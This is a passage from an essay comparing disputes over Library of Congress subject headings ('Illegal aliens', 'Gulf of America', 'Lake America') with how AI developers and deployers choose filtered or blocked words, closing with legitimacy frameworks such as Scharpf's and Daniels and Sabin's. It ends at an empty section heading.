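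Republicans also tried to keep the headings through the Library's budget. In its report on the bill that funds Congress and its agencies, the House Appropriations Committee instructed the Library, "to the extent practicable", to "maintain certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8", the part of the US Code that deals with immigration. In the same report, which the U.S. Congress published in May 2016, the committee recommended $443.6 million for the Library's salaries and expenses. A committee report is not a law, but an agency that ignores one has to ask the same committee for money the next year.

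Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat on the committee, tried to remove the instruction and lost by 25 votes to 24, though four Republicans voted with her. She and her colleague Nita Lowey wrote in a dissent that the Library had long updated its headings as usage changed, for example from "Insanity" to "Mental illness". They wanted the Library to remain free of political influence. On 16 May four Republican members of Congress, including Senators Ted Cruz and Jeff Sessions, wrote to the acting Librarian of Congress demanding the old headings back.

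The Library went ahead with its consultation anyway. As Price reported in *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* (2016), the Library published the proposed changes on 20 May with an online survey that anyone could answer until 20 July. It said it would announce the outcome later that year.

The House passed the funding bill in June, but it never became law, according to *Legislative Branch* by the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library that does research for Congress. Temporary measures funded the Library until 5 May 2017, when a combined spending act replaced them. The negotiators dropped the House committee's instruction. They directed the Library to publish its process for changing headings in the statement explaining the final terms, the U.S. Congress' *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2017). They expected the process to be clearly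 defined, transparent and open to comments from interested people, including those in "the congressional community". They also said cataloguers should consider the current language of statutes, along with reference works, websites and the titles of books in the collection.

Congress therefore never passed a requirement to keep "Illegal aliens". It asked for accountability instead, and it treated the wording of the law as one kind of evidence among several, much as cataloguers already did.

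Even so, the Library kept the heading for another four and a half years. It announced the replacement on 12 November 2021. In the American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021), the association's president, Patty Wong, welcomed the end of headings she called "outdated and dehumanizing."

The result differed from the 2016 plan by one word. "Aliens" became "Noncitizens", as planned, but the second heading was "Illegal immigration" instead of "Unauthorized immigration". Neither version used "Undocumented immigrants". Opponents of the old heading could be glad that the catalogue no longer called people illegal, while its defenders could be glad that the word "illegal" was still there.

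Under the compromise, someone who wants books about people without permission to stay has to combine the headings "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", because "Noncitizens" also covers foreign students and tourists. The Government Publishing Office's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”* gives the example of a report that estimates the legal status of people born abroad. The report used to have the heading "Illegal aliens--United States--Statistics" and now has one heading that begins with "Noncitizens" and another that begins with "Illegal immigration".

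It is hard to prove that pressure from Congress caused the delay, because the Library is slow with many changes. But the Library had already made a decision in March 2016 and promised a final answer within the year, and after May 2017 the House committee's instruction was no longer an obstacle. The revision of "Slaves", which was also large and sensitive, took about a year and a half. Fear of another budget fight seems the most likely explanation. If so, members of the House delayed the change for years with an instruction that Congress as a whole had declined to adopt.

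### "Gulf of America" and "Mount McKinley"

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to restore the name Mount McKinley to Denali in Alaska. The Library of Congress prepared a special list of heading changes dated 13 February. It emailed subscribers about the list at 8.30 a.m. on 18 February, and comments closed that day. Deborah Tomaras, one of the four cataloguers who studied the Library's use of neutrality, passed the notice to colleagues. Lantrip (2025) forwarded it to librarians in Oregon, in *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress*, at about 1.30 p.m., when it was already 4.30 p.m. in Washington.

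Violet Fox, a cataloguing librarian at Northwestern University, wrote on ACRLog, a blog by academic librarians, that the list had 45 proposed revisions. Fox was surprised only by how fast the Library made the changes. Revisions normally take a few months, including a three-week comment period, but these were in force by the middle of March.

The Library of Congress changed the heading "Mexico, Gulf of" to "America, Gulf of" and made the same change in headings for dolphins, coral reefs, oil spills and Second World War campaigns. It also made "America, Gulf of" the broader term for the Bay of Campeche, which is on the coast of Mexico. It added the cross-reference "Gulf of America Oil Spill, 2010", a name nobody used in 2010, to the record for the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

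The Library answered its critics on 19 February, in a statement reproduced in *Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (2025), a cataloguer's blog post. Judith Cannan, who heads the division responsible for the headings, wrote that the Library "defers to the United States Board on Geographic Names" for place names. She referred readers to H 690, the instruction sheet on geographic headings, and didn't discuss any particular objection.

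The American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee sent its objections the next day. It said the new name for the gulf was less than a month old when the Library proposed it, so literature could hardly support it. It also pointed out that Trump's order applied the name to only part of the gulf, the US continental shelf as far as the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba. The committee said the Denali change went against the Library's own guidelines on consulting Indigenous communities. It noted that the Library had ignored some political renamings in the past, and still used "Biafra, Bight of" for a bay off West Africa that others call the Bight of Bonny.

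The objection about the extent of the gulf is the most damaging, because a cataloguer of any political opinion could make it. The order defined the new name for American waters, but the Library applied it to the whole gulf, including the Mexican coast. In its defence, the Library was following the federal databases of place names, which list the whole gulf under the new name.

The point about literature is strong for the gulf but weak for the mountain, because many older books use the name "Mount McKinley" and the national park was called Mount McKinley National Park until 1980. For the mountain, the better objection is that the Library consulted nobody in Alaska. According to the committee, Indigenous people in Alaska had used the name Denali for centuries and opposed the change.

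### "Lake America"

On 27 August 2026 Trump signed an order to rename Lake Ontario, which lies between New York State and the Canadian province of Ontario, "Lake America". *Before “Lake America,” There Was “Lake Frontenac”* (Berthelette, 2026) explains that US federal agencies have to use the new name on maps and in databases, documents and other communications. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied that "Ontario" comes from the language of the Wendat, an Indigenous people, and has been the lake's name for more than four centuries. According to Everybody’s Libraries, a librarian's blog, Trump said openly that he was retaliating against Canada in a trade war.

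The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) announced on 29 August that the federal database of foreign place names already used the new name. The day after the order, Sanford Berman, then 92, had typed a letter to the Library that began "DON'T DO IT".

The Library of Congress scheduled the change on 3 September, published it on 4 September and approved it on 11 September, as Fox reported in *Library of Congress* (2026). This time the Library took no outside comments. It wrote at the top of the list that it was "published without comment period", and cited a 1947 law that set up "a central authority for standardizing geographic names". The ordinary list for the same month, which included "Hymns, Kurdish", took comments until 21 September.

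The approved heading is "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)". "Lake Ontario" remains as a cross-reference, along with more than a dozen other names, including "Lac des Iroquois" and "Kaniatarí:io Lake". The Golden Horseshoe, the heavily populated part of Ontario around Toronto, is now listed under "America, Lake, Region".

In a companion list, also without comment, the Library of Congress changed the captions that explain its shelf numbers. Books on the Canadian shore are still shelved at F1059.O6, in the section on Canadian history, but the caption changed from "Ontario, Lake, region, Ont." to "America, Lake, region, Ont." The caption for the campaigns of 1813, when British and American ships fought on the lake, now mentions Lake America as well.

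Canada's national library, Library and Archives Canada, refused to use the term. In a notice of 25 September, it said it had added the old heading to its own vocabulary, Canadian Subject Headings, and had told its staff to stop assigning the American one (Librarianship.ca, *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”*, 2026). It wanted libraries to be able to keep using the Canadian name. Some libraries in the United States have also declined these changes.

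### How a president's order reaches a catalogue

The US Board on Geographic Names decides what federal agencies call places. In 1947, Congress gave it formal authority, shared with the Secretary of the Interior, so that departments would use the same names. Its members come from federal agencies, and the Library of Congress has a seat on both its domestic and foreign names committees.

Anyone may propose a name to the Board, which ordinarily considers most proposals one at a time. It changes domestic names to match local usage or to deal with a problem, such as an offensive name. For a feature on the Canadian border, it is supposed to coordinate with the Canadian naming authority under a 1989 agreement. But these policies generally don't apply to a name set by Congress, a treaty or an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026).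 In those cases, the Board just announces the name for official use and updates the databases.

In the case of Lake Ontario, Trump signed the order, and the Secretary of the Interior told the Board to carry it out. The Board changed its databases, the Library followed the Board, and libraries that copy the Library's records received the new heading. Only Trump made a decision about the name. The Library's seats on the committees gave it no influence because the committees had nothing to decide.

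Following the Board is usually sensible. The Board uses "Sea of Japan" for what South Korea calls the East Sea, and cataloguers would need a lot of time and knowledge to judge that dispute themselves. A rule they adopted long before a dispute also protects them from accusations of taking sides. The Library of Congress applies the rule to countries as well, and changes a country's name only after the Board has recognised the new one.

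The Board deserves this trust mainly because it looks at local usage and talks to neighbouring countries. When a president skips those steps, cataloguers who follow the Board get the president's choice without the Board's judgment. An AI developer that copies its terms from an official source runs the same risk, since the way those terms are chosen can change.

The Library also had more freedom than it suggested. Fox quotes a passage of H 690 that Matthew Haugen, a cataloguer at Columbia University, had pointed out. It says that the Board's decision is "preferred" for places outside New Zealand but that "catalogers should also consult other standard authorities". The Library's vocabulary already departs from some of the Board's decisions, for example by using "Great Britain" for the United Kingdom. The 1947 law doesn't explain the missing comment period either, because it was already in force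 in February 2025, when the Library accepted comments for a day, and in the decades before.

Trump addressed both orders to the Interior Secretary and the Board, and outsiders don't know whether anyone in government also gave the Library private instructions. Fox described the 2025 changes as "anticipatory obedience", the historian Timothy Snyder's phrase for doing what those in power seem to want before they ask. In 2026 Fox suggested that the Library feared retribution, which is plausible, especially as Trump had dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. The Library's long habit of following the Board is enough to explain why it adopted the names, but fear better explains why it hurried.

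The renamings therefore overrode the Board's procedure, and they entered the catalogue through a rule the Library had made for itself. The Library alone shortened the comment period and then removed it.

### Comparing the three disputes

| | "Illegal aliens" | "Gulf of America" and "Mount McKinley" | "Lake America" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | Students, then the American Library Association; House Republicans tried to stop it | The president | The president |
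| Ground for the government's word | The language of immigration law | An executive order and the Library's rule of following the Board | An executive order and the law of 1947 |
| Time for public comment | Two months | One day | None |
| Time from announcement to approval or use | More than five and a half years | About four weeks | One week |
| Result | A compromise | The president's terms | The president's term |

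The Library moved slowest on the change it had the best evidence for. It had studied "Illegal aliens" for more than a year, consulted its own lawyers and librarians, and asked the public, whereas for the lake it had only a week-old order. The number of records doesn't explain the difference in speed, because the Library could have approved the new headings in 2016 and corrected the 6,900 records afterwards, as it has done with other revisions.

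The disputes also differ in what the politicians wanted. House Republicans asked the Library to keep an existing heading, which took no work and which most readers would never have noticed. Trump's orders led to new words in the catalogue, which drew protests within hours. An override that keeps an old term is easier to overlook and can last longer.

### The case for letting elected officials decide

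When choosing a heading is partly a political judgment, as it plainly was with "Illegal aliens", there is a good argument for leaving it to officials whom voters can remove rather than to unelected cataloguers. Librarians who objected to the House committee's instruction were asking a public body to ignore the representatives who fund it.

The trouble with this argument is that elected officials seldom agree, and in these disputes only some of them had acted. The instruction on immigration headings survived in committee by one vote but was left out of the final terms. The House passed a bill in May 2025 to put "Gulf of America" into law, but it had not been enacted by September 2026, and a similar bill for Lake America had only been introduced. The Senate passed a spending bill that would have barred the use of funds to promulgate any name for the mountain but Denali, but the final law omitted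 that provision. Congress, which is responsible for the Library, had not told it to use any of the three names. A law passed by both houses would be a much better ground for an override than an order by one person or a paragraph from one committee.

Defenders of the old immigration headings also argued, more practically, that lawyers and congressional aides are likely to search for "alien" because Title 8 uses the word. But legislators may leave a word in a statute long after other people have stopped using it, since changing it means amending the law. A cross-reference from "Illegal aliens" still leads lawyers to the right books. The 2017 statement sensibly made statutory language a factor for cataloguers to consider, but not a decisive one.

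Another argument is that the Library of Congress, as its name suggests, exists mainly to serve Congress, so other libraries may copy its headings but can't complain if the headings suit somebody else. Everybody's Libraries, though firmly against "Lake America", accepts that Congress is the Library's main group of users. The argument would be fair if the Library made the vocabulary only for itself, but cataloguers at other libraries help to maintain it and can reasonably expect a hearing before it changes.

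### The case against

Readers in other countries have to use these headings but can't vote for the officials who set them. Most people around Lake Ontario are Canadian. Under a resolution by the United Nations' experts on geographical names, each country's name is acceptable when the countries that share a feature can't agree on one. Google Maps does something similar and shows "Lake America" to users in the United States and "Lake Ontario" to users in Canada.

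A small library that buys its records from a supplier may get "America, Lake" without anyone there choosing it, and may not be able to change it back. A defender of the Library could reply that any national library will follow its own government on place names, and that other countries are free to make their own lists. Canada did so within two weeks, but Library and Archives Canada already had its own vocabulary and staff to maintain it.

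Critics also say that the new headings make books harder to find, since few people will look for Lake America. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the old names remain as cross-references and a reader who types one should still reach the books. The same critics rely on cross-references when they defend changes they like, such as "Enslaved persons". Books do become harder to find in catalogues that don't display the references properly, and for readers who browse an alphabetical list and don't find the lake under O. The harm will also grow if the name changes again under another president, since cataloguers would have to revise the same records twice.

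The haste is harder to defend, because cataloguers use comment periods for more than voting on a name. In 2025 they noticed within two days that the order and the heading described different areas of water. With three weeks, the Library could have kept "Mexico, Gulf of" for the whole gulf and made "America, Gulf of" a narrower heading for the American part, or explained why it would not. It could also have heard from Alaskans about the mountain and from Canadian libraries about the lake. The Library might say, with some reason, that comments would have been pointless because the Board had already adopted the names and the Library was going to follow it. Inviting hundreds of people to object would then have wasted their time and could have looked dishonest.

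The Library also had no urgent need to hurry. Trump gave the Interior Secretary 30 days to carry out each order. If the Library had published the lake heading on 4 September with the usual three weeks for comments, it could have approved the change around the end of the month. An ordinary comment period would have kept the lake's four-century-old name in the catalogue for about two or three more weeks.

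### "Super Intelligence"

Trump next changed the term for AI itself, signing an order on 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stayed the same.

The rule that brought Lake America into the catalogue gives the Library no reason to change its heading "Artificial intelligence", because H 690 covers only places and the Board on Geographic Names has no authority over the names of technologies. Statutory language also favours the existing heading, because the order left the legal definition alone. So does literary warrant, since people who write books on the subject overwhelmingly call it artificial intelligence.

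Even a cross-reference from the new term would cause difficulties. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which is only one possible kind of AI. A reader looking for books on that idea who followed the reference to "Artificial intelligence" would have to search through works on chess programs and spam filters. Cataloguers could add a note that the government uses the term for all AI and most authors don't. If the Library instead replaced the heading, it could not say it was deferring to a board of experts, and the override would be much more obvious than in the case of the lake.

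## One list for everyone or several

Library and Archives Canada could keep "Lake Ontario" because it had its own vocabulary. Most libraries rely on a shared vocabulary, but they can still use a different term in their own catalogue or system, which is called local variation.

### Why libraries seldom change a heading alone

Libraries copy most of their records, and changes to the headings often arrive automatically. In *Proposed changes to Library of Congress Subject Headings*, Gutchlag told New Zealand librarians that the software company Ex Libris loads the Library of Congress's headings into a shared system, and that any change reaches every customer that uses them. A library that did nothing would get the new headings, so the National Library of New Zealand had to create its own records to keep its old ones for Denali and the Gulf of Mexico.

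Some libraries tell readers that the library has no choice over the headings it uses. Delaware Library Catalog's *Geographic Renaming Concerns* (2025), a reply for staff to send to people who complained, explained that the headings "are not locally determined" and that Congress controls the Library of Congress's funding.

Shared headings also let a reader search many libraries at once with one term. The University of Manitoba lost some of that benefit when it replaced "Indians of North America" with local records for Indigenous peoples. According to Hanging Together, a blog by the library cooperative OCLC, the university could not share those records with WorldCat, the cooperative's combined catalogue.

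A local term also needs upkeep, because new records keep arriving with the standard term. Under WRLC's *Local Authority Headings* (2024), instructions from a group of libraries in the Washington area, a program looks for such records every two months and a manager checks the results. WRLC has also written a rule that hides "America, Gulf of" from readers when it is the place name in a longer heading.

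### Local replacements for "Illegal aliens"

Some libraries took on this work to change a single heading. Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, where Sanford Berman worked, was using "Undocumented workers" by 1981. Many more libraries acted after June 2019, when the Library of Congress told the American Library Association that it would not change the heading "Illegal aliens" for the foreseeable future.

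That autumn a working group of the association surveyed libraries about their local changes. *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes* (George, Grant and colleagues, 2021) reports 40 responses, and American Libraries' *Conscientious Cataloging* (2020) reports that more than 35 responding libraries had already made a change. The total number of libraries that had done so was almost certainly higher, because the survey reached only people who saw it advertised online or whom the working group contacted, and one response could represent dozens of libraries that shared a catalogue.

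Most of those who added a new term chose "Undocumented immigrants". They used three main methods.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a local term beside the official one | Yale, 2019 | Readers can search by either term, and updates do not erase the local one | Readers still see the old phrase |
| Replace the term in the library's records | State University of New York (SUNY), 2020 | Staff no longer see the old phrase either | New records bring it back |
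| Change only what the catalogue displays | California State University, 2020 | The records still match the standard, so later official changes work normally | Staff still see the old phrase, and the library needs suitable software |

Yale's library later recognised that its choice had left the offensive phrase visible and had dealt with one heading instead of the wider problem, according to a list of local projects compiled by Kim at the Getty Research Institute.

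The work was also harder than it looked. Staff forgot headings such as "Children of illegal aliens", which are far from "Illegal aliens" in the alphabet. Some automatic updates undid their corrections. Libraries did not agree on a replacement for "Alien detention centers". Some also found that cataloguers had put books about extraterrestrials under "Aliens". Harvard changed more than 8,000 items after over six months of planning, according to the university's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’*.

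Automatic replacement made some records less accurate. In 2016 the association's own experts had advised using a more specific heading than "Undocumented immigrants" for books about people who were not immigrants, but a program that swaps one phrase for another can't identify those books.

### Changing a heading for 37 libraries at once

The Orbis Cascade Alliance, a group of 37 academic libraries in the Pacific Northwest, debated whether each member should make the change separately. In the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group's *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), one cataloguer worried that a single exception would lead to requests for many others. Another had just explained to a colleague that the authorised name for Myanmar was "Burma". The paper also records a fear of having to undo everything, and remember to do so, if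 the Library of Congress finally acted.

Of the 25 members that answered a survey, 23 wanted a common policy. A common policy saves labour. If upkeep took one day a month, 37 libraries working separately would spend 444 days a year on it, while one person working for all of them would spend 12. But agreement took time. The request came in March 2019, and readers didn't see the new terms until January 2021, ten months before the Library of Congress replaced the heading itself.

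Libraries still used different terms after the official change. According to UC SILS's *Subject Headings*, SUNY's libraries accepted "Noncitizens" in March 2022 but rejected "Illegal immigration" and kept their own term, "Undocumented immigrants".

### Translating between vocabularies

A catalogue record can hold terms from several vocabularies, each with a code for its source, so a book can have Homosaurus terms beside its Library of Congress headings. Readers can then find the book using terms from either vocabulary. Some institutions replace headings instead of adding terms beside them. Kim's list includes the Chicago History Museum, which was replacing its LGBTQ headings with Homosaurus terms.

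Local terms disrupt searching across libraries, but software can restore much of it. *From our subjects to yours (and vice versa)*, by John Mark Ockerbloom of the University of Pennsylvania (2020), describes a file that matches libraries' local terms to the standard headings. At the time, a reader of Wikipedia's article "Illegal immigration" could follow a link to books in a chosen library. If the reader chose the University of Colorado Boulder, the program behind the link turned the article's title into the standard heading, "Illegal aliens", then turned that heading into the university's own term, "Undocumented immigrants", and searched for it. Anyone may reuse the file, but somebody has to add each library's terms to it.

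### Ockerbloom's three tests

The day after Trump renamed Lake Ontario, Ockerbloom explained on his blog, Everybody's Libraries, why the Online Books Page would keep the old name. He judges a heading by findability, respect and standardisation.

Findability means using words that readers search for and recognise. "Lake Ontario" does much better on this test, since almost nobody had used the other name before. According to The Canadian Press' *The Associated Press says it will still refer to Lake Ontario* (2026), the Associated Press kept the old name in its news reports for a similar reason, because it needs place names that readers around the world know. An unfamiliar heading does less harm in a catalogue than in a newspaper because a catalogue has cross-references, so findability favours "Lake Ontario" but doesn't settle the choice.

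Respect covers both a library's readers and the people associated with whatever the heading names. Ockerbloom thinks "Lake America" is disrespectful because Trump ignored the people who live around the lake and chose the name to retaliate against Canada. Someone in Texas who likes the new name is a reader too, so calling it disrespectful depends on giving more weight to people who live by the lake. That seems right for a place name, because they use the name most.

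Standardisation is the only test that favours "Lake America". Ockerbloom says the advantages of standardisation usually outweigh dislike of a particular heading, but in this case they are small for him. His software can hold back a revision to incoming records, which is easier than inventing a new term, and can translate "Lake Ontario" into the standard heading when a reader searches elsewhere. He would reconsider if everyday usage changed or a proper consultation took place.

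A library without such software could apply the same tests and reasonably reach the opposite answer, since it would have to correct every new record by hand. That is less likely for Canadian libraries because Library and Archives Canada offers its headings as a free file with quarterly updates, according to Librarianship.ca. A library can therefore use the Canadian name without developing the headings itself.

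### Names that differ by country

Mapmakers can follow a United Nations resolution, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that accepts each country's name for a shared place when the countries can't agree on one. A similar recommendation for charts, reproduced by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives "English Channel/La Manche" as an example and makes an exception for small charts where printing both names is impractical. South Korea has an interest in the rule because it wants maps to show "East Sea" beside "Sea of Japan".

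The rule gives only countries a say. It gives no standing to "Kaniatarí:io", one of the lake's Indigenous names, or to New York State, although Fortune (2026) reports that its governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state wouldn't use "Lake America".

Google Maps also varies place names by country. *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US* (Crellin, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it follows official government sources. Users in the United States and Canada each see only their own government's name. Everyone else sees both, as "Lake Ontario (Lake America)", according to Axios' *Apple joins Google in renaming Lake Ontario to "Lake America"* (2026). People in the two countries that disagree therefore get less information about the disagreement than people elsewhere. Someone in Rochester, on the lake's southern shore, sees a name that the state government has rejected.

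Showing different names in different countries also failed for some Canadians. Several Ontario government websites that use Google's maps, including the provincial liquor board's, began to label Lake Ontario "Lake America". According to Axios, Canadian visitors see "Lake Ontario" only if the site's provider has set its location to Canada. Visitors couldn't change this setting, and the officials responsible apparently didn't know that they could.

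### What can vary in an AI system

An AI system allows local variation in more places than a catalogue does. In 2026 these places are of four kinds, which differ in who controls them and how much they can change.

| Kind of variation | Who chooses | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's filter | The organisation that offers the system to its users | Which prompts and answers the system blocks | What the model has learned, and limits the developer has fixed |
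| User setting | The user, or a parent | Tone, wording and some limits on sensitive content | The deployer's filters and the model's training |
| Regional version | The company, often to satisfy local law | Filters, stock answers and sometimes later training | Usually the original training data |
| Open-weight model | Anyone able to run it | Outside filters, and the model's behaviour through more training | Gaps in the original training data, unless somebody supplies the missing text |

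Deployers have the most convenient controls. Microsoft's Azure customers can add blocked terms and choose how severe a passage must be before the built-in classifiers act, though they need Microsoft's approval to turn some of those classifiers off. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a policy the deployer writes. A hospital could allow explicit medical language and a primary school could forbid it, without either having to train a new classifier.

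Users usually have less control. They can ask a chatbot to avoid a word or to speak bluntly, within the limits the developer and deployer set. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers' accounts and decide whether extra limits on sensitive content apply.

Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, so other people can run and alter it on their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its model R1. DeepSeek's own app withheld answers on subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. People could bypass the app's filter without any retraining by running R1 elsewhere, but the model often still avoided the subject or repeated the official account because of its original training. Changing these responses required further training, with engineers and a large set of examples.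 The American company Perplexity did this in February and released the result as R1 1776.

If a developer removes text before training, no setting can restore it, and further training may not fully make up for it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats only partly restored the missing knowledge, although the models could use such facts when the prompt contained them. A lasting gap is the purpose of filtering out text about weapons, but filtering out pages about same-sex marriage would leave every deployer and user with a lasting gap that none of them chose.

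### Two towns and one word

Suppose two English towns, Alderby and Birchwick, use the same chatbot to answer residents' questions. Alderby has a long-settled community of Romany Gypsies, who call themselves Gypsies and hold a Gypsy horse fair every June. In Birchwick, most of the people whom the word might be used to describe are Roma families from Slovakia, who know it mainly as an insult. Alderby's council wants the chatbot to use "Gypsy" freely, and Birchwick's council wants it never to use the word.

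Each council is listening to the people the word describes, so a single list would wrong one of the two communities. The company therefore lets each town set its own filter on answers. But when someone in Birchwick asks when the horse fair is, the filter blocks the reply because it contains the fair's name. A Romany Gypsy who has moved to Birchwick also finds that the chatbot can't name her people.

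Birchwick's council wanted to stop the chatbot from calling Roma families Gypsies. An instruction to call people what they call themselves, and to leave the names of events alone, would achieve this without a filter. Alderby could use the same instruction, so the towns never needed different rules. The chatbot would say "Gypsy" or "Roma" depending on which word the people being discussed use for themselves.

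Other disagreements do need different settings. When residents ask about the history of prejudice, Alderby might want the system to print insults in full, and Birchwick might want it to replace some letters with asterisks. No single rule would satisfy both towns, and residents can learn the history with either setting.

It would be more serious if Birchwick's councillors, tired of a dispute over a caravan site, blocked every question containing "Gypsy". A family that used the word when asking where it may legally camp would get no answer. This setting withholds information from the people it concerns, which is a much stronger reason for the company to forbid it than a preference about wording.

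If the developer had deleted every page containing "Gypsy" before training, Alderby's permissive setting would let the chatbot use the word, but the chatbot could provide little information about the fair or Romany history. Birchwick's council might never notice the gap.

### Objections to variation

Having several lists is a more serious problem for AI than for libraries. A program can translate the heading "Illegal aliens" into "Undocumented immigrants" because both libraries have the books, but when one AI system refuses a question that another answers, a program can't turn the refusal into an answer. Several lists also make testing harder. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 versions of a system, and a developer that tests only the default may miss a harmful combination. It would help to offer fewer settings, limited to differences that people want.

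Local control could also weaken protection. A deployer might switch off a harassment filter to please its loudest users, and the people those users harass may have no say. Developers therefore keep some limits that deployers can't change. These limits usually concern harmful answers, but Birchwick's caravan dispute shows why they should also protect harmless questions from being blocked.

Regional versions can also serve censorship. A company that can answer differently in each country will find it harder to tell a government that it can't comply with a demand. A single worldwide list avoids that pressure, but a government that gains influence over it can affect everyone. Canadian libraries kept "Lake Ontario" because they could vary from a standard that an American president had changed. The effect of regional versions depends largely on whether users can see the other versions. A Canadian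 reader can still look up "Lake America", but a user of a public chatbot in China may have no lawful way to see what the same company's model says elsewhere.

Finally, variation favours institutions with money and skill. Nearly a quarter of the responses to the 2019 survey came from libraries with no separate search system. Those libraries couldn't use the kind of display rule that California State University built into its own system. Running and retraining an open-weight model takes much more money and skill. Sharing the work reduces the gap, as it did when the Orbis Cascade Alliance borrowed California State's rules instead of writing its own. Small organisations could also share filter settings, but they would share any mistakes in them too, so somebody would still have to check how the settings worked on local questions.

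## What a legitimate procedure for AI lists would need

A decision about a word is legitimate if people who dislike the decision still have good reason to accept it. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) sets a stricter standard for governments, whose claims to authority must establish a moral duty to obey. Nobody has to obey a filter list, because the program deletes a page or blocks a question without anyone's cooperation. But the people affected still decide whether to put up with the list, evade it or ask somebody else to take it over, and how the company made it should matter to them.

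### Participation, process and results

Scharpf describes two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they come from the preferences of the people they bind, so a heading that readers voted for would have it even if it led them to the wrong books. Decisions have output legitimacy when they serve those people's common interests, which includes protecting minorities from a majority that abuses its power. A heading chosen by one cataloguer alone would have output legitimacy if it led everyone to the right books.

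In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) objects that this division leaves out what happens between the public's demands and the final decision. Schmidt calls the missing part throughput legitimacy. A process has it if the people in charge answer for their decisions, outsiders can get information, organised groups can get a hearing, and the work is efficient. The Library of Congress's tentative lists and comment periods mostly provide this kind of legitimacy.

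*The limits of proceduralism* (Steffek, 2019) criticises throughput legitimacy for its fuzzy borders, and Schmidt admits that they can be unclear. For example, the 300 emails about the feminism heading could count as participation or as part of the process. Steffek's more serious objection is that unelected expert bodies can use throughput legitimacy to excuse themselves. An AI company could likewise publish its reasons, invite comments and go on deleting the same pages.

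A good process can't make up for bad results. Auditors estimated that C4's word list removed a far larger share of documents in African American English than in White-aligned English. Even if Google had consulted everyone beforehand, it would have needed a very good reason for a gap that large. Jake Monaghan, who writes on political legitimacy, argues that even a highly reliable procedure must not fail disproportionately for certain people.

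Participation also has limits. Scharpf thinks majority rule is fair only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which takes a strong shared identity. The users of a worldwide chatbot may have nothing in common except that they use it, so if they voted on which words it should avoid, a small group would have little reason to accept losing. Scharpf also points out that voters in one country can approve a policy that harms people in another, as happened to Canadians with "Lake America". For AI lists, giving the people affected a hearing is a better form of participation than letting customers vote.

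### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

Health services and insurers can't pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about who should go without. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) reports that some countries set up commissions to agree on principles, but that these proved too general and unclear to settle real cases. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed agreeing on a fair process instead. Their original article, *Limits to Health Care* (1997), dealt with the legitimacy of insurers' decisions, so this process doesn't depend on having an elected decision-maker, which makes it a good fit for AI companies.

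*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) sets four conditions. Decision-makers must publish the grounds for their decisions. They must rely on reasons that the people concerned can agree are relevant, even if those people would weigh them differently. They must be willing to revise decisions in light of new evidence and arguments. Finally, somebody must enforce these requirements. Daniels adds that the people affected should be able to appeal.

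A relevant reason for a filter entry is one that the owner of a deleted page could be expected to accept, such as that most pages with the word are abusive. The fear that a journalist might embarrass the company does not meet that standard. GitHub's block on "communist" fails because the company never published a reason to assess.

Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that almost any consideration can pass as relevant. The body that decides which treatments Britain's National Health Service must fund has gradually added considerations such as the severity of an illness, innovation and extra weight for patients near the end of life. Its members have no rule for weighing these, so they rely on intuition, and nobody can tell whether habit or lobbying has shaped it. Badano also objects to adding up small benefits to many people until they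 outweigh a large loss to a few.

Both criticisms apply to filter lists. A developer could cite safety, quality and respect, which are all relevant, and still reach whatever result it wanted. The earlier calculation, which weighed the harm of abusive documents against the loss of harmless ones, also adds up small harms in the way Badano criticises. A developer can meet much of the objection by writing down its weights before it sees the figures for a word. It should also set a limit on wrongful deletions for any one group, and no total benefit should override that limit.

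*The ethical canary* points out that people disagree about fair procedures as well as about principles. But they probably disagree less about procedures. Two people who dispute whether "queer" is an insult could still agree that somebody should read some of the pages containing the word before a program deletes them all.

### The argument from cataloguing to AI

The case for learning from libraries has five premises and a conclusion.

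1. Cataloguers choose disputed words for many people who have no part in the choice.
2. Reasonable people disagree about some of these words even when they have the same evidence.
3. Anyone who makes such choices for others owes them reasons, a hearing and a way to correct mistakes.
4. Libraries have a procedure that provides these things.
5. AI developers make the same kind of choice.
6. Therefore AI developers owe people a procedure, and the libraries' procedure is a good model.

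The disputes over headings support the claims about cataloguers' choices and reasonable disagreement. The claim that cataloguers owe people reasons and a hearing is a moral one, and anyone who thinks a private company owes people only what its contracts require would reject it for AI. Libraries' procedure works only some of the time. The Library of Congress's comment period exposed an error in the feminism proposal, but the Library took no comments on Lake America.

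The comparison between cataloguers and AI developers is the weakest step in the argument. One part of the conclusion could also be true without the other, since AI developers could have a strong duty to follow some procedure even if the Library's would suit them badly.

### Where headings and filters differ

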